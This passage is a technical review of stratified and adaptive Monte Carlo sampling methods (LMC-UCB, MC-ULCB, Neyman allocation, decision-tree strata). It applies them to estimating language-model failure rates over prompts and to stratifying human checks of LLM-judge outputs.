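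Mathematicians also study even coverage without reference to any particular function. They measure it by star discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the volume of any box with one corner at the origin and the share of points inside that box. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods replace independent random points with sequences designed to keep this number low (Hickernell, Kirk and Sorokin, *Quasi-Monte Carlo Methods*, 2025). According to *Expected star discrepancy based on stratified sampling* (2025), the discrepancy of such sequences shrinks like 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors, where N is the number of points, while that of independent random points shrinks like 1/√N. Placing one random point in each cube, called jittered sampling, falls between the two and keeps enough randomness for the estimate to be unbiased.

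Even coverage with a single point in each cell gives no information about the variance within the cell, so an evaluator has no direct way to compute a standard error. *Adaptive stratified Monte Carlo using decision trees* (Chopin, Wang and Gerber, 2025) recommends placing two points in each cell instead. The same budget then covers half as many cells, each twice the volume, which raises the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2^(2/d) in d dimensions. The variance quadruples in one dimension but rises by only 15% in ten.

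### A flatter rule than Neyman's

Even coverage treats a flat region and a steep one alike. To see how the calls should shift towards the steep one, suppose the domain has K strata and f is close to linear within each. Cut stratum k into S_k cubic cells and place one point in each. The cells have sides S_k^(1/d) times shorter than the stratum's, so the standard deviation inside a cell is σ_k/S_k^(1/d). Each cell has weight w_k/S_k. (In its general variance formula the paper divides by S_k twice, which is a slip in notation.) Adding up the S_k cells gives stratum k's contribution:

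S_k × (w_k/S_k)² × σ_k²/S_k^(2/d) = w_k²σ_k²/S_k^(1+2/d).

Under Neyman's assumptions the contribution was w_k²σ_k²/n_k, so the only change is in the exponent of the number of calls. At the best allocation, one more cell must reduce the variance by the same amount in every stratum. The reduction is proportional to w_k²σ_k²/S_k^(2+2/d), and setting it equal across strata gives

S_k proportional to (w_kσ_k)^(d/(d+1)).

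The exponent is 1 in Neyman's rule, while in the new rule it is 1/2 in one dimension, 2/3 in two and 10/11 in ten. If one stratum is 100 times as variable as another of the same size, it gets 100 times as many calls under Neyman's rule. Under the new rule, it gets 10 times as many in one dimension, 22 times in two and 66 times in ten.

The rule spreads points more evenly than Neyman's because extra points both add values to average and make the cells they come from smaller. In one dimension, doubling S_k cuts a stratum's contribution to the variance to an eighth, compared with a half under independent sampling. A steep stratum therefore needs fewer extra points before it stops dominating the variance. In high dimensions, doubling the number of cells hardly shortens their sides, so the rule approaches Neyman's.

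For smoother functions, the rule spreads points still more evenly. *Monte Carlo integration of C^r functions with adaptive variance reduction* (2022) analyses one-dimensional functions with r continuous derivatives, using a method whose variance in each subinterval is inversely proportional to the number of points raised to the power 2r+1. The same calculation then gives an exponent of 1/(r+1), which is 1/2 for r = 1, as above, and 1/3 for r = 2.

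Some practitioners allocate samples more evenly than Neyman's rule prescribes, even where the rule is optimal. *Adaptive Multidimensional Integration* (2020) describes VEGAS+, an integration program that raises the estimated standard deviations to the power 0.75 when allocating samples. VEGAS+ draws its points independently within each cube, so the best exponent is 1. The lower exponent serves only to make the allocation less sensitive to the program's own estimates.

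### The algorithm

LMC-UCB needs a partition into K equal cubic strata, an upper limit L on the slope of f, and a small probability δ with which its guarantee may fail. It then works in four steps:

1. Cut every stratum into S̄ equal cubes, where S̄ is about (n/K)^(d/(d+1)), and evaluate f at one random point in each. This is the pilot.
2. Compute the standard deviation σ̂_k of the S̄ values in each stratum and add a margin, as MC-UCB does. The margin is A times the side of a pilot cell, divided by √S̄, where A = 2L√d × √log(2K/δ).
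3. Divide the remaining n − KS̄ evaluations according to the rule above, with the inflated standard deviations in place of the true ones. Round each S_k down until the stratum splits into that many equal cubes, but never below S̄.
4. Cut each stratum into its S_k cells, take one point from each, average the values within the stratum, and combine the averages using the stratum weights.

With 10,000 evaluations in one dimension, Carpentier and Munos's recommended K is 100. Each stratum gets ten pilot cells, so the pilot uses 1,000 evaluations and leaves 9,000. A pilot cell is 0.001 wide, and with A = 10 the margin is 0.003. MC-UCB's margin after ten calls would be 4.3 for outcomes between 0 and 1. LMC-UCB's margin can be much narrower because the limit on the slope means the function can vary only slightly within each cell, so ten evenly spread values describe the stratum well.

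This advantage depends on L, which the user must supply before seeing the function. If L is too low, the guarantee does not hold. If it is much too high, the margins are much larger than the estimates and every stratum gets about the same number of cells.

### An oracle that knows the slope everywhere

MC-UCB's oracle knows one standard deviation for each stratum and accepts the strata as they are. The oracle for LMC-UCB is stronger. It knows g(x), the steepness of f at every point x (formally, the length of the gradient), and it can divide the domain into any n cubes, large or small, before placing one random point in each. Carpentier and Munos prove that for large n its variance cannot be lower than

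(1/12) × (∫ g(x)^(d/(d+1)) dx)^(2(d+1)/d) / n^(1+2/d).

For n equal cubes the variance approaches

(1/12) × ∫ g(x)² dx / n^(1+2/d).

Both variances fall with the same power of n, so knowing the slope everywhere improves only the constant, and it improves nothing if the slope is the same throughout. For example, if a one-dimensional function has slope 10 on a tenth of the interval and slope 1 on the rest, the integral for equal cells is 10.9 and the oracle's expression is about 2.2, so the oracle has a fifth of the variance. Because variance falls as 1/n³ in one dimension, even coverage can match the oracle with 71% more evaluations. Under independent sampling, making up a fivefold difference in variance would take five times as many evaluations.

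The restriction to cubes keeps the comparison fair. With cells of any shape, an oracle could group the points where f takes nearly the same value (its level sets), even if they were spread across the whole domain. With n such groups, the variance can fall to order 1/n³ in any number of dimensions, which no algorithm that starts without knowing f could match. Carpentier and Munos point out that finding the level sets is much harder than computing the integral. For prompts, it would mean sorting them by failure probability before making any calls.

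### What the theorems guarantee

Carpentier and Munos prove three results about LMC-UCB's pseudo-regret, defined here as its pseudo-risk minus the oracle's lower bound. Theorem 1 applies when the slope of f is continuous and bounded. If K grows with the budget n, but somewhat more slowly, the pseudo-regret shrinks faster than n^(−1−2/d). LMC-UCB then matches the oracle in the limit, including the constant.

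Theorem 2 gives a bound for finite budgets. It also assumes that f has limited curvature, so that a straight slope approximates it well over short distances. Apart from constants and a logarithm, with probability at least 1 − δ the pseudo-regret is at most

n^(−1−2/d) × [(K/n)^(1/(d+1)) + (1/K)^(1/(d+1))].

The first term, KS̄/n, is the share of the budget that the pilot uses, and it grows with the number of strata, K. The second term shrinks as K grows. It reflects the change in slope within a stratum, which the algorithm does not adjust for because it gives all the cells in a stratum the same size.

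Setting K to about √n balances the two terms (Theorem 3). The excess, as a fraction of the oracle's variance, is then of order n^(−1/(2(d+1))), again ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

The bound's constants are too large for it to serve as a practical guarantee. They include a factor of 700 and the fourth power of L + 1. If the limits on slope and curvature are both 1, the bound for 10,000 evaluations in one dimension is more than 10,000 times the oracle's variance. The rate is more informative because it shows how quickly the extra variance due to learning falls as the budget grows.

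### The experiment

Carpentier and Munos tested the algorithm on a single function of one variable,

f(x) = sin(1/(x + 0.1)), plus sin(1/(x − 0.7)) where x is greater than 0.9.

The function oscillates quickly near zero, flattens out, and becomes steep again in the last tenth of the interval. The experiment compared LMC-UCB with simple random sampling and with even coverage, which places one point in each of n equal cells, averaging the squared error over 10,000 runs at each budget. LMC-UCB and even coverage were both roughly 100 times as efficient as simple random sampling. LMC-UCB did better than even coverage, but the difference is visible only in a second plot that omits simple random sampling. Most of the gain therefore came from spreading the points evenly, which requires no learning.

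A larger gain was possible, since putting this function into the two formulas for large n gives an oracle variance about a fifteenth of that of even coverage. With a budget of 100, however, the pilot uses 30 evaluations. Because the variance falls as 1/n³, even a perfect allocation of the remaining 70 to the final cells would have 2.9 times the oracle's variance. With a budget of 10,000, the pilot uses only a tenth of the evaluations, and the factor falls to 1.4.

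The test also used a much smaller A than the theorems call for. Carpentier and Munos set A to 10 in their illustration with 100 evaluations, which makes the margin 0.19. The test function's steepest slope is about 91, for which the formula gives an A of several hundred. The margin would then be around 10, while the function's values stay between −2 and 2, so LMC-UCB would have spread its points almost evenly.

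The function is not differentiable, although the paper attributes the results to its differentiability. At x = 0.9 it drops suddenly by 0.96. A cell with a jump inside it adds an error of order 1/n², which outweighs the combined error of order 1/n³ from all the other cells as n grows. A jump exactly on the border between two cells does not add this error. The jump at 0.9 falls on a border when the number of equal cells is a multiple of ten, such as 100.

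### From one dimension to a space of prompts

Describing a prompt takes more than one dimension. The table shows how the results change as the number of dimensions grows, with a budget of 10,000. All columns except the last ignore the need to round to whole numbers of cells. The third column uses a linear function, for which even coverage divides the variance of simple random sampling by n^(2/d).

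| Dimensions (d) | Exponent in the allocation rule | Gain from even coverage | Relative gap to the oracle, ignoring constants | Strata (K) in Theorem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100,000,000 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 10,000 | 0.22 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 40 | 0.46 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 6.3 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 80 | 0.99 | 1.3 | 0.94 | 1 |

The gap also equals the share of the budget that the pilot would use with √n strata. In ten dimensions, the pilot would use two-thirds of the evaluations to decide where to put the remaining third. Reducing the ten-dimensional gap to 0.10, its value in one dimension, would take 10²² evaluations.

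Carpentier and Munos acknowledge that n must grow exponentially with d before the pseudo-regret becomes negligible. They write that this is unavoidable, because cells are small only if the domain is cut in every direction. Spreading samples evenly without learning has the same weakness. Halving a domain along each of its d axes produces 2^d cells, which is 1,024 in ten dimensions and over a million in twenty.

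Rounding makes this worse. When n is 10,000, Theorem 3's formula for K gives a single stratum in seven or more dimensions, so there are no strata to divide the samples among. In ten dimensions, LMC-UCB would divide that stratum into 1,024 cells and base its estimate on 1,024 points, leaving most of the budget unused. The next possible number of cubes is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which exceeds the budget. For a linear function, the variance would be about 2.4 times that of simple random sampling with all 10,000 evaluations.

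Carpentier and Munos respond that if the algorithm spends its leftover budget on random points across the whole domain, it is always at least as efficient as simple random sampling, up to a negligible term that grows only with powers of log d. They say this can be proved but do not include the proof. The claim is also modest, since proportional allocation over any fixed strata never has higher variance than simple random sampling either, and it needs no pilot.

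The number of dimensions prompts have is partly an empirical question. Language models can turn a text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that places similar texts close together. The texts may occupy only a thin, curved surface within the space of possible embeddings, and the number of dimensions of this surface is their intrinsic dimension. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) estimates the intrinsic dimension of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. For five embedding models that take an instruction or prefix naming the task, the estimates ranged from about 11 for clustering to 81 for search. At 11 dimensions the relative gap for 10,000 calls is 0.68, and at 81 it is 0.95.

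A narrower set of prompts can have fewer dimensions. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of variations that language models generated from medical texts. For one small model, the estimates ranged from 4 to 32, depending on how much randomness the model used. With four dimensions, the gap would be 0.40. Spreading samples evenly may therefore help somewhat when an evaluator studies close variants of one request, but much less for a month of varied traffic.

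A function may also depend on only a few of its inputs. Chopin and colleagues exploit this by using a decision tree to shape the cells. They evaluate f at N random points, then repeatedly cut the domain in half along whichever axis most reduces the variance within the pieces, until there are N boxes of equal volume. They then evaluate f at one new point in each box. Their oracle is the same kind of tree built from the true variances, and they prove that the sampled tree's rate comes arbitrarily close to the oracle's for functions that increase steadily in every input.

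If a linear function has 50 inputs but only ten of them matter, the oracle's tree never cuts along the other 40. Its error, measured as a standard error, falls as N^(−0.556). That is slower than N^(−0.6), the best possible rate in ten dimensions, but faster than N^(−0.5) for independent points. In their experiments the method improved on simple random sampling in up to 50 dimensions, although the 50-dimensional function was a favourable case in which later inputs had less and less influence. The tree can also miss a pattern altogether. The two halves of the wave cos(2πx) have the same mean and the same variance, so a cut down the middle appears to achieve nothing and the tree never makes it. (Chopin and colleagues give a sine wave as their example, but its halves have different means, so the cut would help.)

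All of these methods also require a way to draw a point from any chosen cell. This is easy for a cube of numbers, but there is no general way to write a prompt that belongs at a chosen location in embedding space. An evaluator can instead group existing prompts by their embeddings and select from the groups. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) tested several ways of choosing a varied subset of a benchmark, such as repeatedly adding the prompt farthest from those already chosen. These subsets reproduced the full benchmark's scores about as well as random ones did. This is only weak evidence against even coverage, because the methods underrepresent crowded regions by design, and a stratified estimate would use weights to correct for that.

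A language model's own randomness is easier to cover evenly, because the model itself supplies a way to convert numbers between 0 and 1 into text. *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses evenly spread numbers to generate varied answers to the same problem. Each answer still has the same probability as under ordinary sampling. The method needed 25% to 47% fewer samples to reach the same chance of at least one correct answer. However, it only spreads out the answers to one prompt and does not help in choosing among prompts.

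Even with few dimensions and a way to draw prompts from every cell, pass/fail outcomes do not fit the theory. If the model always gives the same output to the same prompt, f is 0 or 1 everywhere and jumps at the boundary between passing and failing prompts. Only the cells that this boundary crosses contribute variance. When the boundary is reasonably smooth, it crosses about n^(1−1/d) cells, so the variance is of order n^(−1−1/d) instead of n^(−1−2/d). In ten dimensions, with 10,000 calls, the reduction in variance relative to simple random sampling falls from a factor of 6.3 to 2.5, ignoring constants.

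If the model's output varies from one call to the next, f can be a smooth failure probability, but each call yields only a pass or a failure, not the value of f. For a prompt with a 2% failure rate, the variance of that outcome stays the same however small the cell around the prompt becomes.

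## Choosing the strata when outputs are random

Carpentier and Munos allow for random outputs in their 2012 paper on the number of strata. Evaluating the function at x returns f(x) + s(x)ε, where f(x) is the true value, ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and s(x) sets the size of the noise at x. The distribution of ε may depend on x, so this setup also covers pass-or-fail outcomes. For a language model, f(x) is p(x), the chance that prompt x yields a failure, and s(x) = √(p(x)(1−p(x))) is the standard deviation of one outcome on that prompt.

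### Differences between prompts and randomness within them

The variance inside a stratum then has two parts:

σ_k² = (variance of p(x) across the stratum's prompts) + (average of p(x)(1−p(x))).

The first comes from differences between prompts, and the second from the model's randomness on each prompt. The table shows three invented strata, each with a failure rate of 2% and therefore a σ_k² of 0.0196. The last column is for an oracle that can divide the stratum as finely as it likes and then use Neyman allocation.

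| Prompts in the stratum | Between prompts | Within prompts | Oracle's lowest variance × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail 2% of the time | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| A tenth fail 20% of the time, the rest never | 0.0036 | 0.0160 | 0.0016 |
| 2% always fail, the rest never | 0.0196 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who calls each prompt once cannot tell these strata apart, because a randomly chosen prompt fails 2% of the time in all three. Calling each prompt twice distinguishes them. The two outcomes differ with probability 2p(x)(1−p(x)), so half the rate of disagreement estimates the within-prompt variance. For estimating the failure rate itself, however, a new prompt is always at least as good as a repeat if there are enough prompts, because m calls on each of n/m prompts give a variance of (m × between + within)/n.

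Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same split and measures both parts for many pairs of language models answering the same questions. The randomness of the answers usually adds more noise to the difference in scores than the choice of questions does. On the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error due to the questions is typically less than half that due to the answers. But subtracting one model's score from another's cancels variation in question difficulty that affects both models. This cancellation doesn't occur when estimating a single model's failure rate, so differences between prompts probably matter more there than in these comparisons.

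### The noise floor

As strata get smaller, the prompts inside each become more alike and the between-prompt part vanishes, but the within-prompt part remains. Carpentier and Munos prove that Σ w_kσ_k approaches ∫s(x)dx, the average of s over the whole domain. The oracle's variance therefore approaches

(∫s(x)dx)²/n.

No choice of strata can go below this. In any stratum, σ_k² is at least the average of s², which is at least the square of the average of s. So σ_k is at least the average of s, and taking the weighted sum over strata gives the result.

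LMC-UCB therefore loses its faster-than-1/n rates when outputs are random. Spreading the calls evenly, with one in each of n tiny cells, removes the variance caused by differences between prompts but leaves a variance of ∫s(x)²dx/n. That is higher than the oracle's floor unless s is the same everywhere. In the middle row of the table, even coverage would leave 0.0160/n, compared with 0.0016/n for the oracle, so with noisy outcomes most of the gain can come from unequal allocation.

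In the example with ordinary, sensitive and adversarial prompts, Neyman allocation had a variance of 0.00208/n. The same three failure rates are compatible with different floors on the variance. If all the prompts within each stratum are equally likely to fail, the floor is 0.00208/n and finer strata would not reduce the variance. If the prompt alone determines the outcome, the floor is zero.

### Making the model deterministic

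An evaluator can remove the noise by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next token. But p(x) then jumps between 0 and 1, so the smoothness assumption fails, as it did for LMC-UCB. *Extensible grids* (2014) suggests oversampling the cells that contain a jump and gives an algorithm that finds them as it samples. *Adaptive stratified sampling for non-smooth problems* (2021) describes an algorithm that repeatedly looks for a cut that would reduce the variance and splits a stratum there.

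A lower temperature can also change the failure rate. A prompt that fails 2% of the time in normal use may never fail at temperature zero, so the evaluator would get a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce variance. Fixing the random seed leaves the average unchanged, but Wang calls it brittle because it works only on the exact same model. Fixing the seed also may not make p(x) smoother, because prompts with slightly different wording may still have unrelated outcomes.

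### How many strata

Finer strata bring the oracle closer to the noise floor, but an algorithm such as MC-UCB must then estimate more standard deviations from the same number of calls. To find the best compromise, Carpentier and Munos assume that f and s are Hölder continuous with exponent α, meaning that moving a distance h changes either function by at most a constant times h^α. With α = 1 the slope is bounded, and smaller values allow rougher functions.

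Cut a d-dimensional domain into K equal cubes. Each has sides of length K^(−1/d), so f and s vary inside it by at most about K^(−α/d), and Σ w_kσ_k exceeds its limit by no more than that order. The oracle's variance is then above the floor by at most the order of

K^(−α/d)/n.

(The paper's introduction omits the minus sign, but the proposition itself has it.) Learning the standard deviations with MC-UCB adds up to K^(1/3)n^(−4/3), ignoring logarithms. The first term falls as K grows and the second rises, so the best K makes them about equal:

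K^(−α/d)/n = K^(1/3)n^(−4/3), which gives K^(1/3 + α/d) = n^(1/3), and so K = n^(d/(d+3α)).

Their theorem uses this number, which makes the total excess over the floor of order n^(−(d+4α)/(d+3α)). They also show that no algorithm using convex strata of one shape can improve on this rate for every such function.

The table shows the formula's results for 10,000 calls with α = 1. The third column comes from rounding down to a whole number of cuts along each axis.

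| Dimensions (d) | K from the formula | K after rounding | Calls per stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 278 |
| 5 | 316 | 243 | 41 |
| 10 | 1,194 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 3,008 | 1 | 10,000 |

The formula ignores constants and is a poor guide when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.57%, 10,000 calls would produce about 57 failures, so at least 967 of the 1,024 strata in ten dimensions would contain none. The evaluator also has to know α. Even if p(x) has α = 1, s(x) is only guaranteed to have α = 1/2, because the square root is steep near zero. In one dimension, that raises K from 10 to 40. Carpentier and Munos leave open whether an algorithm could estimate α quickly enough while sampling.

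In their experiment, they price an Asian option with a strike price of 120. A random path drives the asset's price, and they stratify only on where the path ends, so the rest of the path acts as noise. With budgets of 200 and 2,000, MC-UCB's error first fell and then rose as they added strata, and the number of strata with the lowest error was higher for the larger budget. MC-UCB never did worse than proportional allocation on the same strata.

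In a later paper, *Toward Optimal Stratification for Stratified Monte-Carlo Integration*, Carpentier and Munos (2013) ran MC-UCB at a strike price of 90 with 5, 10, 20 and 40 equal strata. The best number of strata was 10 for a budget of 200, 20 for 2,000, and 40, the largest they tried, for 20,000. The formula gives 4, 7 and 12, so it is too low by a factor of about three, but it predicts the growth fairly well. The choice hardly mattered in this test, as the worst number of strata had a mean squared error 3% above the best at the smallest budget and 8% above it at the largest.

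### Refining the strata while sampling

Equal cubes divide the domain equally finely everywhere, although a function may vary in only a few places. The 2013 paper shows that learning can add less error when the strata are unequal in size. For strata with weights w_k, the error added by learning is proportional to Σ w_k^(2/3), which is K^(1/3) when all K weights are equal. If an evaluator instead halves the domain repeatedly towards one spot, the strata have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The sum then never exceeds 1.71, about the same as for five equal strata, however many cuts the evaluator makes. This division would suit a model whose failures cluster in one small region.

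The paper's algorithm, MC-ULCB (Monte Carlo Upper-Lower Confidence Bound), chooses the strata as it samples. The user supplies a tree of possible cuts, each dividing a stratum into two halves of equal weight. The algorithm then works in four steps:

1. Treat the whole domain as one stratum and start sampling it.
2. Halve a stratum once it has enough samples, provided that its estimated w_kσ_k is large compared with the margin of error. Continue in the same way with the halves. With high probability, this exploration uses at most a quarter of the budget.
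3. Compare all the partitions that the explored part of the tree allows, and choose the one with the lowest Σ w_kσ̂_k plus a penalty proportional to Σ w_k^(2/3)/n^(1/3).
4. Spend the remaining budget on that partition, much as MC-UCB would.

Samples drawn before a stratum is split must remain useful afterwards. If they were drawn independently, one half might have hardly any, so MC-ULCB places each new point in whichever half has fewer, then in whichever quarter within that half has fewer, and so on down the tree. The counts in two halves never differ by more than one, and Carpentier and Munos prove that the average stays unbiased and that its variance is no higher than with independent draws.

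When one half of a stratum is clearly more variable, the algorithm gives it more points. It sets the shares using a lower confidence bound on that half's variability and an upper bound on the other's, so the allocation falls between equal shares and Neyman's. If the algorithm later leaves the stratum uncut, the uneven sampling will still have been at least as efficient as random sampling of the whole stratum.

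The oracle here is given the best partition in the tree and every standard deviation. MC-ULCB's guarantee has the same form as the MC-UCB bound for the partition in the tree that minimizes that bound. However, it has a larger constant and an extra factor of log n that Carpentier and Munos do not know how to remove. The constant also contains 320 × (1/σ + 1), where σ is the standard deviation over the whole domain. At a failure rate of 0.57% this is about 4,600, so the guarantee is of little use for 10,000 calls. It also does not cover strata outside the tree, and someone has to design that tree for prompts before the first call.

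The algorithm did better in practice than these constants suggest. The table gives mean squared errors for the option with a strike price of 90, averaged over 10,000 runs.

| Method | n = 200 | n = 2,000 | n = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 5.1 | 0.51 | 0.051 |
| MC-UCB with the best K tested | 4.56 | 0.449 | 0.0431 |
| Earlier adaptive method (Etoré and colleagues) | 4.32 | 0.425 | 0.0413 |
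| MC-ULCB | 4.08 | 0.395 | 0.0382 |

MC-ULCB's error was 20% to 25% below that of simple random sampling and about 11% below that of MC-UCB with the best number of equal strata. On a typical run with 2,000 samples, it ended with about 15 strata, which were smaller where the payoff varied more. Carpentier and Munos set two of its parameters after studying the range of the payoffs. The comparison has no oracle, so it is unclear how much lower the error could have been.

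### Strata from a decision tree

Chopin and colleagues also fit the strata to the function, using their decision tree, but they place one point in every stratum instead of allocating points by the σ_k. They therefore need no samples to learn the σ_k of extra strata, and splitting a stratum further can never raise the variance of the final estimate.

The theory behind the tree method assumes evaluations without noise. When outputs are random, the method can do worse than simple random sampling, because it uses half of the n calls to build the tree and only the other half for the estimate. Even with perfect strata, its variance is then 2∫s(x)²dx/n. Simple random sampling uses all n calls for the estimate and has a variance of (between + within)/n, where the within-prompt part is ∫s(x)²dx. The tree method can therefore have a lower variance only if differences between prompts account for more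 than half of the total variance. In the middle row of the first table they account for 18%, and the tree method's variance would be at least 0.032/n, compared with 0.0196/n for simple random sampling.

When failures are rare, the tree also has little to learn from. With 2,000 calls and a failure rate of 0.57%, the first 1,000 calls would contain about six failures. After a few cuts, most pieces would contain none, so every further cut would look equally good and the method would choose an axis at random.

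### Grouping prompts by their chance of failing

Evaluators of AI models usually start from existing categories rather than cubes. Morikawa and colleagues mention classes, subgroups, domains and confidence bins as possible strata. Topic is a convenient choice because an evaluator knows it before calling the model and can get the weights from a traffic log. But stratifying by topic reduces the variance only if failure rates differ between topics.

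Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) show in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* that the best strata under proportional allocation are groups of inputs with similar values of p(x), whatever their subject, because the choice of strata affects only the between-prompt part of the variance. K-means clustering forms these strata by dividing the values of p(x) into K groups so that the total squared distance to the group averages is as small as possible.

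The best choice of strata can be different under Neyman allocation. Suppose an evaluator in the three-stratum example can keep only two strata and has to decide where to put the sensitive prompts, which fail 2% of the time.

| Sensitive prompts grouped with | Proportional: variance × n | Neyman: variance × n |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts (0.1% fail) | 0.00479 | 0.00316 |
| Adversarial prompts (30% fail) | 0.00547 | 0.00248 |

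K-means would group the prompts that fail 2% of the time with the ordinary prompts, which fail 0.1% of the time, because 2% is much closer to 0.1% than to 30%. This grouping is right for proportional allocation. Neyman allocation does better when the 2% prompts are grouped with those that fail 30% of the time, because the ordinary prompts, which are 90% of the total, then form a very predictable stratum that needs few calls for its size.

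Because p(x) is unknown in practice, Fogliato and colleagues (ECCV 2024) replaced it with a classifier's confidence in its own answer. They estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images to text labels, on a range of classification tasks with ten strata each. Grouping images by confidence generally gave more precise estimates than clustering their embeddings, and using a larger CLIP model's confidence worked better still. Stratifying did not help on one task but cut the mean squared error to about a tenth on another. Gains that large may not be possible for a language model that samples its outputs, because the sampling creates a noise floor. A classifier has none, since it gives the same answer to an image every time.

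Confidence was less reliable for deciding how many images to label in each stratum. On the Pascal VOC 2007 images, Neyman's rule with standard deviations computed from confidence assigned too few labels where confidence was close to 1, although outcomes there varied considerably. On some tasks the rule did worse than simple random sampling. Correcting the larger model's confidence against true outcomes solved the problem, but the researchers used labels for half of each dataset, which an evaluator with a budget of 100 labels could not do. They recommend k-means on confidence with proportional allocation as the default, with as many strata as possible. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, which uses unequal allocation and groups questions by semantic entropy (how much a model's answers differ in meaning), found that five strata was at or near the best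 number.

### Grouping outputs for human review

An evaluator can also stratify the outputs after the model has produced them. This helps when running the model is cheap and human judgement is expensive. Strata made of prompts can't bring the sampling error below the noise floor, because each new call to the model adds randomness. Strata based on the content of existing outputs can, because those outputs are fixed. The evaluator then estimates the failure rate of that pool of outputs, which differs slightly from the model's true rate. For 100,000 outputs and a failure rate of 0.57%, the difference has a standard error of 0.024 percentage points.

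*Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin et al., ECIR 2026) studies language models that judge how relevant a document is to a search query. People have to check a sample of these judgements to find out how far to trust the model. The paper examines which features best predict whether the model's label agrees with the human one, for three models and three document collections. The table gives the range of pseudo-R², where 0 means that a feature has no predictive value and 1 means that it predicts agreement perfectly.

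| Feature | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| The label the model assigned | 0.211 | 0.622 |
| Probability of that label | 0.027 | 0.256 |
| Perplexity (how unlikely the model found its own output) | 0.007 | 0.213 |
| Gap between the two most likely labels | 0.008 | 0.113 |
| Gap between the most and least likely labels | 0.000 | 0.097 |
| Assigned label and its probability together | 0.238 | 0.634 |

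The label a model assigned was the best single feature in all nine combinations, because the models' mistakes were concentrated in particular labels. The label predicted a model's errors better than the model's confidence in it did.

Merlo and colleagues then simulated the checking. They drew judgements in proportion to the strata's weights until the 95% confidence interval for the average error extended no more than 0.05 either way. For Llama 3.1 8B on the Robust 2004 collection, simple random sampling needed about 1,045 human labels, while sampling from three strata based on the assigned label needed 246. The largest saving was for Qwen3 30B on the same collection, where six strata based on the label and its probability reduced the number from 824 to 115, the source of the paper's headline figure of up to 85%. Savings on the other two collections were smaller, from 12% to 51% with the label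 alone. They report average estimates close to the true values, but not how often the intervals contained those values, which matters when sampling stops after so few labels.

Stratifying did not always save labels, and it sometimes increased the number needed. Two strata based on the label and perplexity saved almost nothing for Llama on Robust 2004, and with Mistral 7B on another collection they needed slightly more labels than simple random sampling. The researchers also estimated Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. With Mistral on Robust 2004, this took 3,025 labels with two strata and 1,298 without stratification. They attribute the increase to the uneven strata, because more than 85% of the pairs fell into one stratum and the estimator for κ needs a fair number of labels from each.

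A judge's numerical score can define strata in the same way. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), using three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems whose answers cite evidence. They divided outputs into ten bins by score and sampled each bin in proportion to its size. In their main tests, using the scores again to correct the estimate reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Unequal allocation helped more in some cases, but it increased the error where human verdicts varied despite confident scores, much as it did on the Pascal VOC images.

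Their results also depend heavily on which methods are compared. RobustASI, which directs human labels to the outputs where the automatic scores are least certain, beat a version of itself with uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the ten score bins with proportional allocation for only four.

Unequal allocation helps more when the judge's reliability differs greatly between strata. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) stratifies by the quality being rated, such as an aspect of empathic communication. It finds the largest savings when the judge predicts human ratings well for some qualities and badly for others, and when the well-predicted qualities make up most of the evaluations. Human raters can then concentrate on the other qualities.

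Some evaluators deliberately sample verdicts evenly, however common each one is. To check an automatic judge, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) took 15 items from each of nine models and spread them evenly over the levels of the judge's score, so that borderline cases got enough attention. The paper acknowledges that the resulting statistics describe the judge's reliability on that sample, not its average agreement on the benchmark's raw output. Weighting each stratum by its share of the raw output would estimate that average from the same human labels.

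## TS-Neyman: binary failures and the danger of a small pilot

Once the strata are fixed, the simplest way to approximate Neyman allocation is a two-stage rule. The evaluator makes a few pilot calls in every stratum, then allocates the rest using Neyman's formula, treating the pilot's standard deviations as exact. This plug-in rule requires only one pause to look at results, which is convenient when calls run in batches or people judge the outputs. With pass/fail outcomes, though, it can estimate the failure rate less accurately than sampling without strata.

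### A pilot without failures

In the three-stratum example, suppose the evaluator has 2,000 calls and spends 20 in each stratum on the pilot. Ordinary prompts fail once in a thousand calls, so there is a 98% chance that all 20 pass. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the rule allocates no more calls to that stratum, which holds 90% of the prompt distribution. Even with a pilot of 200 calls per stratum, which takes 30% of the budget, there is an 82% chance that all the ordinary prompts pass.

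After 20 passes, the ordinary stratum's term in the variance formula stays at 0.9² × 0.000999/20, or about 0.0000405. The oracle's total variance at 2,000 calls is 0.00000104, so this one term is about 39 times as large. The oracle's variance falls as 1/n, so the ratio grows to about 390 at 20,000 calls.

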